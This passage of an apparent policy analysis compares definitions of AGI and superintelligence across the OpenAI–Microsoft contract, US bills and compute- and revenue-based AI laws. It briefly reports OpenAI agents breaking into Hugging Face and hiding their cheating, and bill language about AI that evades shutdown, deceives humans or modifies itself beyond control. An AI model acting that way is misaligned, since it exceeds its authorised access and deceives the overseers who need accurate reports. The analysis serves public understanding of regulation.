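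OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. An AGI system would then be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", according to OpenAI's description, which VentureBeat quotes. The exclusion was originally meant to keep such a powerful technology out of commercial use, according to a Financial Times report that The Decoder summarises.

The Charter's definition of AGI sets a minimum level of capability but no maximum, so a licence to pre-AGI technology excluded AGI and everything beyond it, including any superintelligence. Microsoft would presumably have kept its licence to the older models, but their value would have depended on how fast AI improved after it reached human level.

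For example, suppose a licence to OpenAI's newest models earns $10 billion a year from 2027 to 2032, AGI arrives at the end of 2028, and nobody pays for the older models after that. A licence that stops at AGI earns $20 billion out of a possible $60 billion. If human level is a brief stage and earnings double every year as the models keep getting better, the licence earns $30 billion out of a possible $630 billion. The trigger costs Microsoft two-thirds of the total in the first case and 95% in the second.

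Microsoft couldn't easily have replaced what it lost. The Decoder reports that the contract barred it from pursuing AGI itself before 2030, a restriction that ended when the contract changed in October 2025.

### The $100 billion test

In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which the companies hadn't disclosed, contained a financial test for AGI. According to the report, which Simon Willison quotes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder describes the financial test as an addition to the requirement that AI outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

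A profit figure is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but profit depends on prices, costs and competition as well as on what a system can do. If five companies built AGI in the same year, competition might leave none of them with much profit. A popular product that nobody would call AGI could also earn $100 billion in profit over enough years.

The reported wording also required only the *ability* to generate the profits. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so a test based on actual profits would have put AGI many years away. A test of ability requires only a forecast of what a system could earn, and a board that wanted to declare AGI could have found an optimistic forecast.

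The test makes more sense as protection for investors, whose rights wouldn't end until OpenAI could pay them in full. When OpenAI capped its investors' profits in 2019, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and so hardly a constraint, according to emails that GeekWire found in court filings. California Insider, citing a memo to Microsoft's board, reports that by January 2023 Microsoft's target return was $92 billion on $13 billion invested. That target was due to rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it.

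If the AGI test used the same rising target, the threshold for AGI rose too. Four annual increases of 20% would raise $92 billion to about $191 billion. A machine that qualified as AGI in 2024 might fail to qualify four years later with the same abilities.

It isn't clear how much Microsoft still stood to lose at this stage. GeekWire says a declaration by OpenAI's board would have cut Microsoft off from future models. But a source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. At least one of these accounts is incomplete, and the contract text that would settle the question isn't public.

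### October 2025: a panel, and rights beyond AGI

In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" (quoted in *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse*). According to Nolan, Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, based on one high-performing model. Whatever Altman intended, the worry was reasonable, because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and had the sole right to do so.

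OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure as a more conventional company, and a large investment led by SoftBank depended on the restructuring. Under the agreement OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

The panel addressed the conflict of interest but not the vagueness of the definition. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies didn't name the panel's members or publish its criteria, and that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no shared definition. Impartial experts would still have had to decide whether "most" meant most wages or most workers, if the contract kept that wording.

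The more important change was to Microsoft's rights to models and products, which would now run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". In the hypothetical example with doubling earnings, Microsoft would keep its licence for the whole $630 billion. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI on its own. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it would face limits on computing power, which are much easier to check than whether a system meets a definition of AGI.

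So the trigger remained, but most of its effect was gone. If AGI had been verified, this would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, the revenue-sharing agreement, and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would expire in 2030 anyway.

Through revenue sharing alone, OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue. OpenAI's revenue exceeded $20 billion in 2025, so the payments would come to about $4 billion a year if all of that revenue counted. Forecasters' median dates for AGI run from 2027 to 2050, partly because the forecasters use different definitions. At the 2025 level of revenue, the payments between those two dates would total about $90 billion, and a panel with no published criteria could have leaned towards either date.

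On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement saying their own terms hadn't changed. According to OpenAI (2026), the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for deciding whether anyone had achieved it remained the same. The statement doesn't give the definition. The profit test may have disappeared by then, because the restructuring had replaced the capped profits the test referred to.

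### April 2026: the end of the trigger

Two months later the companies changed the terms after all. Under the agreement OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. It keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

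The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was no longer in force. The Financial Times reported the same in an article that The Irish Times also ran, as *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the expert panel has been eliminated and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI.

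The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, says the immediate cause of the change was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon, which Microsoft thought might break their contract. A disagreement over AGI doesn't seem to have caused it. OpenAI said the new terms removed "bottlenecks". Microsoft's public reason was greater predictability. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," and said the company no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the AGI clause.

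Under the October terms, the revenue share would have ended whenever the panel verified AGI, so the outcome for both companies depended on that date. Now it ends in 2030 at the latest. Compared with the October terms, OpenAI may pay more if the panel would have verified AGI in 2027, but probably pays much less if verification would have taken until 2050.

Altman and Nadella had expressed doubts about the term well before they dropped it from the contract. In February 2025, Nadella described companies awarding themselves an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and in August Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* contrasts these remarks with the October agreement, which still tied a lot of money to AGI.

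The criticism is fair, especially as both men already led their companies when they made the original deal in 2019. But OpenAI later changed its view of AGI. In March 2025 it wrote that it used to see AGI as a single discontinuous moment and now saw the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". If that is right, a contract that ends rights when AGI arrives will always draw an arbitrary line between two similar systems, and the companies will have good reason to fight over where it goes. A date such as 2030 or 2032 is just as arbitrary, but the companies can't dispute whether it has arrived.

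OpenAI has since given AGI less prominence elsewhere. Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki have set a goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and they would rather define that goal than try to "satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI". The principles Altman published in 2026 contain less about AGI than the 2018 Charter does, according to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

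In September 2026, Brockman said of AGI that he thought "we're there", but his remark did not change what OpenAI and Microsoft owed each other. Before October 2025, if OpenAI's board had formally decided that the company had reached AGI, Microsoft might have lost access to every later model.

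## Bills that name AGI or superintelligence

Since July 2025, members of the US Congress have proposed a committee to study AGI, a testing programme that would warn Congress about superintelligence, and prison terms for people who build it. They wrote these bills while OpenAI and Microsoft were removing AGI from their contract. The bills differ more in what they would do than in how they define AGI or superintelligence.

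### The definition that Congress dropped

The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604*, which Senator Mike Rounds introduced on 31 July 2025, would create a steering committee on AGI in the Department of Defense. It defines AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems designed for specific tasks. The definition sets only a minimum, so the committee's work would also cover superintelligence. The bill doesn't specify which humans to compare systems with or how many tasks count as "most". The word "potential" also lowers the threshold, because a system might qualify before it matches human intelligence.

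This vagueness would do little harm under S. 2604, because the committee's work wouldn't require anyone to decide whether a particular system is AGI. The committee would study how AI might reach AGI, what rival countries are doing, and how the US military could use AGI and defend against an enemy's. It would report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025), a page on a bill-tracking site, lists no action after the bill's introduction, but Congress put a committee very similar to the one the bill proposed into the annual defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that an earlier version of the act defined AGI in the same words as S. 2604. The final text, copied in a database of AI laws as AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), renames the body the Artificial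 Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and keeps several references to AGI, but defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem".

The committee can do most of its work without a definition of AGI. It has to write a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, and the act gives systems that approach or achieve AGI as an example. Existing systems set that threshold, not human performance, so it rises whenever a better model appears. Even if Brockman is right that AGI has arrived, the committee still has to plan for more advanced systems.

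The gap matters more when the committee assesses whether other countries are close to AGI. Kraus says people commonly understand AGI as AI that could automate most job functions that require human thinking. The definition Congress dropped was about tasks, and the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys expected machines to master every occupation decades after they mastered every task. An official who defined AGI by jobs could therefore report that a rival was much further from it than an official who defined it by tasks would.

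Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, are more concerned that the committee won't do much. It has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before its report is due. As of 30 June 2026, no public document showed whether the department had set it up by the April deadline, although the law doesn't require the department to tell the public. Their summary of the House and Senate drafts of the defence act for fiscal 2027 mentions provisions on autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' AI, but no definition of AGI. The final act may differ from both drafts.

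### Three traits, all of them required

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), on 29 September 2025. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", all of these traits:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
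- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It can potentially modify or enhance itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

The second trait is almost the same as S. 2604's whole definition of AGI, so a superintelligence in S. 2938 is roughly an AGI that is also autonomous and able to change itself. This is closer to Aguirre's definition of AGI, which is AI that is smart, general and autonomous, than to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

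Requiring all three traits narrows the category, but the wording on self-modification is loose. The AI only has to enable software "to potentially exhibit the capacity" to change itself in ways that "could plausibly" escape control. A coding agent with access to the software it runs on might already meet that condition.

The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" widens the category again. Without it, a developer could avoid the definition by leaving out one trait, for example by selling a model as a chatbot and letting customers add the software that allows it to work unsupervised for days. With the phrase, the chatbot counts as superintelligence if that software is easy to add and the model has the other two traits. This is a sensible precaution because small additions can greatly change a model's performance, as GPT-6 Astra's very different scores with two harnesses showed.

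S. 2938 doesn't specify how to measure "easily". A change might take the developer's engineers an afternoon but be impossible for anyone else, or it might be technically simple but cost $10 million. A change can also become easier over time. Suppose a company releases a model in January, when making it autonomous would take a large team a year, and in June someone else publishes free software that does it in an hour. The model could become a superintelligence under the bill in June, even though the company hasn't changed it.

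S. 2938 would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and help Congress determine whether they could become superintelligent. If superintelligence "seems likely to arise", the department would propose ways to prevent or manage it, including nationalisation. Because this condition depends on a forecast, the work could start before any system met the bill's definition of superintelligence. The department's first recommendations would be due within 360 days of the bill becoming law.

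Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a summary of the bill, says the bill has "real enforcement teeth" because developers face a fine of at least $1 million a day if they refuse to take part in the testing or deploy a system without doing so. The fine applies to systems trained with more than a certain amount of computation, whether or not they are close to superintelligence.

### Either of two tests

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much harsher bill on 3 September 2026. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary, gave two tests for superintelligence. A system would qualify by passing either one:

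- It exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit, capabilities that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks".
- It has "sufficient capabilities" to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whether by overthrowing the US government or just by "undermining" it.

The first test nearly copies the second trait in S. 2938, including the phrase about modification. In the older bill, human-level performance is one of three necessary conditions, while in this summary it is enough alone. The summary also replaces "most" domains with "a broad range", which could mean fewer than half. For example, a prosecutor could argue that a system that matches people in 40 fields out of 100 does so across a broad range, even though 40 is not most of them.

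The bill would ban developing or deploying superintelligence and have a new federal department supervise the destruction of any that existed. Individuals who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

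The sponsors described the target differently elsewhere on the same day. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence" and says the bill would also ban systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Sanders wrote of "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control" in a post quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A mind smarter than any human is far more capable than one that matches people across a broad range of tasks. Sanders' version also combines intelligence with independence, while the summary required a system to meet only one of its two tests.

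The definition had changed by the time Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September. Their press release, which the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. The definition no longer includes the words "match", "a broad range" or "undermining".

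The sponsors published the full text with the release. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) summarise the definition much as the release does. None of these summaries mentions systems that can easily be modified. The sponsors may have removed the phrase or just left it out of the short version. The phrase would matter a great deal in a criminal law, because it could make a developer guilty over a system that didn't qualify until someone else improved it.

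The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" probably matters less than the change from "a broad range" to "most". Hardly any system will perform at exactly human level, so excluding exact ties makes little difference. The threshold depends heavily on who "human" refers to, because exceeding a typical adult in most domains is much easier than exceeding the best person in each.

The second test is also hard to apply, because nobody can safely check directly whether a system could destroy humanity. Officials would have to infer it from narrower abilities, such as hacking or designing weapons. The answer also depends on how well people can defend themselves. If vaccines and computer security improved enough, a system that once had "sufficient capabilities" might no longer have them.

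Small differences in wording affect which systems this test covers. Ganglani (2026) argues in the blog post *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that it would arguably cover a narrow model that can design a pathogen. But Stan describes a system able to plan *and carry out* the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A model that only designed a pathogen, leaving people to make and release it, might not qualify.

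Such a model could still fall under another part of the bill. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Stan instead describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, a difference that would matter a great deal to a company.

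### AGI in one bill, superintelligence in another

The table puts the definitions side by side.

| Text | Term | What a system must do | What the text sets in motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2604, July 2025 | AGI | Have the potential to match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks | A study by defence officials |
| S. 2938, September 2025 | Superintelligence | Match or exceed people across most domains or tasks, work autonomously, and potentially modify itself beyond control | Testing and reports to Congress |
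| Defence act, section 1535, December 2025 | AGI | Not defined | A study by defence officials |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, summary of 3 September 2026 | Superintelligence | Match or exceed people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or be able to disempower humanity | A ban, with prison terms |
| Same bill, release of 23 September 2026 | Superintelligence | Exceed people across most domains, or be able to destroy or disempower humanity | A ban, with prison terms |

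The standard "match or exceed" human performance defined AGI in July 2025. It was part of the definition of superintelligence in September 2025, and by September 2026 it was enough for superintelligence on its own. Under the September 2026 summary, developers could have gone to prison for a system that the Department of Defense would have planned to adopt under the July 2025 bill.

All of these thresholds are well below Bostrom's, which requires a system to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains. The hypothetical system whose four abilities reach a skilled adult's level between 2030 and 2040 shows how large the difference could be.

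This system matches people at most of the four in 2035 if "human" means a skilled adult, or in 2039 if it means the best person. To meet Bostrom's definition, it would have to be far ahead of the best person at all four. By AI Futures' standard, that means a lead of 800 points, twice the gap between a skilled adult and the best person, which the system would reach in 2052 at 100 points a year. The 3 September wording could therefore make the system illegal 17 years before it became a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

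Legislatures don't have to follow Bostrom's definition, but the low thresholds in these bills could mislead people about what they are supporting. Someone who wants to ban "a mind smarter than any human" might not want to ban a machine that is as good as an ordinary accountant, translator and programmer.

### Three invented systems

Imagine three machines that differ in the traits the bills rely on:

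- The adviser matches human experts in most fields, but it only answers questions. It can't act on its own, change itself or disempower anyone.
- The agent is level with typical adults in most fields. It works unsupervised for months and can rewrite its own software in ways its owners may be unable to stop, but it isn't capable enough to disempower humanity.
- The saboteur is worse than people in most fields, but it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

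| Definition | Adviser | Agent | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in S. 2604 | Yes | Yes | No |
| AGI in section 1535 | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |
| Superintelligence in S. 2938 | Only if the missing traits are easy to add | Yes | No |
| Superintelligence in the 3 September summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Superintelligence in the 23 September release | Depends on who "human" refers to | No | Yes |
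| Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense | No | No | No |

The adviser is the sort of tool that Aguirre wants companies to build instead of AGI. It has expert knowledge and leaves every action to people, yet the 3 September summary would have banned it. The later wording might ban it too. The adviser doesn't exceed experts, but it easily exceeds typical adults, who know little about most fields.

The agent is less skilled than the adviser and probably harder to control. S. 2938 covers it because it is autonomous and can change itself. The 23 September definition does not cover it if "human" means a typical adult or anyone better, because the agent only equals typical adults. Its ability to modify its own functions would still be a precursor characteristic, so the sponsors may have meant to cover it that way. If the bill still covers systems that can easily be modified, the agent might also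 qualify as a superintelligence, especially if it can make the improvements itself.

The saboteur is the most dangerous of the three, and neither S. 2604 nor S. 2938 covers it. Under S. 2938, even a fully autonomous saboteur that rewrote its own code wouldn't be a superintelligence, because it falls short of people in most fields. This gap is the best argument for the second test in the Sanders-Casar bill. A machine that could defeat humanity would probably need to be good at strategy, hacking, persuasion and other skills, so it might not be very narrow, but it wouldn't have to be good at most of what people do.

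Under S. 2938, the Department of Energy would still test the saboteur if that system used enough computing power, because the tests cover weapons risks and loss of control as well as superintelligence. A definition that misses a dangerous system does less harm when the bill has other provisions that don't depend on that definition.

### How early a ban should apply

Supporters of broad wording can argue that a ban on superintelligence has to take effect before anyone builds it. Developers learn much of what a model can do only after training it. If the first system over the threshold is as dangerous as Sanders and Casar fear, prosecution afterwards won't help much. A low threshold leaves room for measurement errors and for abilities that testers overlook.

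The slow pace of government is another reason. The same defence act that created the steering committee also ordered a framework for assessing the military's AI models. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the framework isn't due until June 2027, and the department doesn't have to assess its major systems until January 2028, two years after the act became law. If accelerating progress took AI systems from the level of a skilled adult to well beyond the best human in six months, officials working at that pace would miss the whole transition.

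Some people at AI companies think the danger justifies a ban. The Los Angeles Times quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, who thinks the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity" on the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

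A low threshold is a problem because existing systems may already meet it. Axios noted that Sanders announced his bill on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Brockman said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Astra matched people at most economically valuable work, it also matched them across a broad range of tasks, so the bill summary published that day would have made it an illegal superintelligence. Some researchers in the Cybernews survey thought AI could already match a well-trained person at a wide range of tasks. On their view, the summary's ban probably covered a product already on sale.

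Ganglani disagrees, arguing that no current model comes close to general superhuman performance because the best ones still fail at tasks a competent intern can do. Those failures are real, but a system can fail at many things an intern can do and still exceed people across "most domains", because that wording allows it to be worse than people in nearly half of them.

The definition isn't ready for a criminal law if reasonable people can disagree about whether it makes a product on sale today illegal. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. Even if courts upheld the law, a cautious company might stop work on something like the adviser. Casar, however, told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about "medical breakthroughs". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised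 the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously, but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right".

A bill can restrict advanced AI early without defining superintelligence broadly. The Sanders-Casar bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which it identifies by computing power, until the new department had set rules. After that, Stan reports, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Because these checks would apply earlier, the permanent ban could have a much higher threshold. The change from "a broad range" to "most" raised the threshold somewhat.

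The precursor characteristics could undo this. If Casar is right that the bill bans systems with the capacity to deceive humans, the ban would cover some existing systems however the bill defines superintelligence. Axios notes that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 also tried to hide their cheating. If instead the department only has to watch for these characteristics, they are reasonable early warning signs.

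The bill is unlikely to become law soon in a Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder AI rules. All three bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027. Lawmakers elsewhere have the same aim. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in both the United States and Britain.

### The Statement and the Accord

A ban can also start from a much higher threshold. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, concerns AI that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition and to the one in the encyclopaedia article *Superintelligence ban*, which refers to AI that would surpass people in "nearly all domains". The adviser, the agent and the saboteur would all fall below this threshold.

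The Statement calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. The Sanders-Casar ban would be permanent. The Statement's high threshold suits a public statement, since people who disagree about today's models can all sign it and no court has to apply it. As a law, it would have the opposite weakness to the Sanders-Casar summary, because a developer could build the saboteur without breaking it.

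The White House Accord on Super Intelligence uses the word in another way. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations that American government documents would now use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* comments that he seemed unaware that the word already had a specific meaning in AI.

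A week later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the Accord. The Associated Press described it as a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Its title probably uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. If so, Trump and Sanders used the word for very different things in the same month, and Trump's promise to "encourage" superintelligence applied partly to chatbots.

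The renaming wouldn't change the meaning of a bill like S. 2938, which has its own definition, but it could cause confusion in a law that relies on common usage, as section 1535 does with AGI. If the next defence act required officials to prepare for "super intelligence" without defining it, they couldn't be sure whether Congress meant the software already on their computers or a machine that outperforms everyone.

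## Laws that use other thresholds instead of human level

Several laws already apply to the most capable AI models without using the terms AGI or superintelligence. Developers take on duties under these laws when they train a model with more than a certain amount of computation, and some duties also depend on the developer's revenue. AI companies also have their own safety rules, which take effect when a model has a specific dangerous ability. None of these thresholds requires anyone to decide whether a model is AGI.

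### Training computation

The European Union's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. According to the European Commission's online copy of *Recital 111*, a model belongs in this class if its abilities "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Bills in the US Congress also use "match or exceed", but to compare AI with people rather than with other AI.

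Comparing models takes time, so *Article 51* of the Act presumes that a model belongs in the class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The total includes fine-tuning and the creation of synthetic training data. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, and the European Commission can add a model that falls below it.

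Developers of these models have to test them, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding access to a model, fining its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or having the model withdrawn from sale (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

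S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate, also uses a computation threshold. Developers' duties would apply to any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", ten times the EU's threshold. The system doesn't have to be general-purpose, so a weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have to go through the same testing programme as a chatbot. The bill also defines superintelligence, but that definition affects only what the Department of Energy would study and report.

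Outsiders can check a count of operations because there are two ways to estimate it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission, describe one method that starts from the hardware and another that starts from the size of the model. Suppose 10,000 chips each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

10,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25

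For the second method, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 13 trillion tokens gives

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25

If the developer claimed it used only three trillion tokens, the second estimate would be about 7 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold. A regulator could then ask what the chips did for the rest of the 90 days. The company that rents out the chips could supply the first estimate without seeing the model. Undeclared training runs are harder to find, and for those Erben and colleagues discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

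Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* points out that a developer usually knows before training starts whether it will pass the threshold, because it has to reserve the computing power in advance. *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing. S. 2938 would cover a developer once it takes steps to start a training run. Officials would probably need a finished model to test before they could apply a definition that refers to human ability.

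A threshold for training computation has no upper limit, so it still covers a system far above human level if training that system used enough computation. It would not cover such a system if someone built it with less computation than the threshold.

### How a computing threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed today is C and it falls by a factor of f each year, the amount needed after t years is

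C ÷ f^t

If the number of operations needed to train a model with a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. That would be far below the threshold in S. 2938 and just above the EU's. About five weeks later, it would fall below the EU's threshold too.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites published estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

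| Yearly reduction | Computation needed after two years | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 10^24 | 1 year |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

In the last row, the number of operations needed for the ability falls below even 10^23, the approximate threshold above which the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model that generates language or images as general-purpose. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds. It adds that governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

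In Europe, however, France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to spare local companies from the rules, according to Bertuzzi's (2025) MLex report, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. By April 2026, tens of models were about to pass 10^25, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The higher American threshold will also catch more models over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful exceed 10^26 now, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

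Whether a computing threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Suppose the leading model uses 10^26 operations today, and each year leading developers quadruple their computation and efficiency triples. In two years, the leading model will use 1.6 × 10^27 operations, but matching today's leading model will take only 1.1 × 10^25. A law meant to cover the leading models would have to raise its threshold sixteenfold, while a law meant to cover a fixed level of danger would have to cut it to a ninth. Human level would be a fixed level of ability however a law defined it, so a computing threshold meant to mark it would have to keep falling.

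Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This fits the Act's comparison with other models, and it would work at any level of ability. But a model could then leave the class because other models had improved. A model that was among the best in 2027 and could help design a virus might be unremarkable by 2030 but still just as useful to a terrorist. The European Commission suggested on an earlier page that society may have adapted to such models by then. That seems plausible for some dangers, such as fake images, but much less so for a virus.

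*Beyond Training* (2026) also found that no existing threshold counts the computation used to run a model, although some models do far better when they can spend longer on a problem. It cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list using more computation after training as one of four ways to get leading abilities while staying below a training threshold. The others are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a model. A developer could also run a million copies of a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations. Even if the copies together formed what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence, neither the EU's presumption nor S. 2938 would apply. The Commission could still designate the model, since the grounds for doing so include its autonomy, its scalability and the tools it can use.

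### Company revenue

Illinois, California and New York use both computation and revenue as thresholds. All three regulate developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and place the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". Illinois's SB 315, in the version that one chamber passed, defines these as frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had "annual gross revenues in excess of $500,000,000 in the preceding calendar year".

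Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says New York's law also requires more than $100 million in computing costs, which would set it apart from the other two. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the thresholds in the three laws "materially identical", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) doesn't mention a cost test. Skadden may be describing New York's law as it was before the state overhauled it.

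Revenue is the easiest of these thresholds to verify, because accountants and tax authorities already check it. It doesn't measure what a model can do, so a superintelligence is no harder to classify than a chatbot. A revenue threshold mainly identifies the companies that can afford audits and paperwork.

The revenue threshold is based on the previous year's revenue, which doesn't include money from investors. Suppose a new company raises $5 billion, trains the most capable model in the world in 2027, and sells nothing until 2028. Under the state laws, it would be a frontier developer with the lighter duties, but its 2028 revenue couldn't make it a large frontier developer until 2029. If it used the model only for internal research, it might never become one.

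A federal proposal would exempt this company entirely. U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, but it doesn't count a company as a frontier developer at all unless its revenue in the previous year, including affiliates, was more than $50 million.

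| Law or proposal | What starts the duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | In force, with fines possible since August |
| California's law | 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, perhaps with a cost test | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same as California's | Signed in July, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
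| S. 2938 | 10^26 operations | A bill that lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it |
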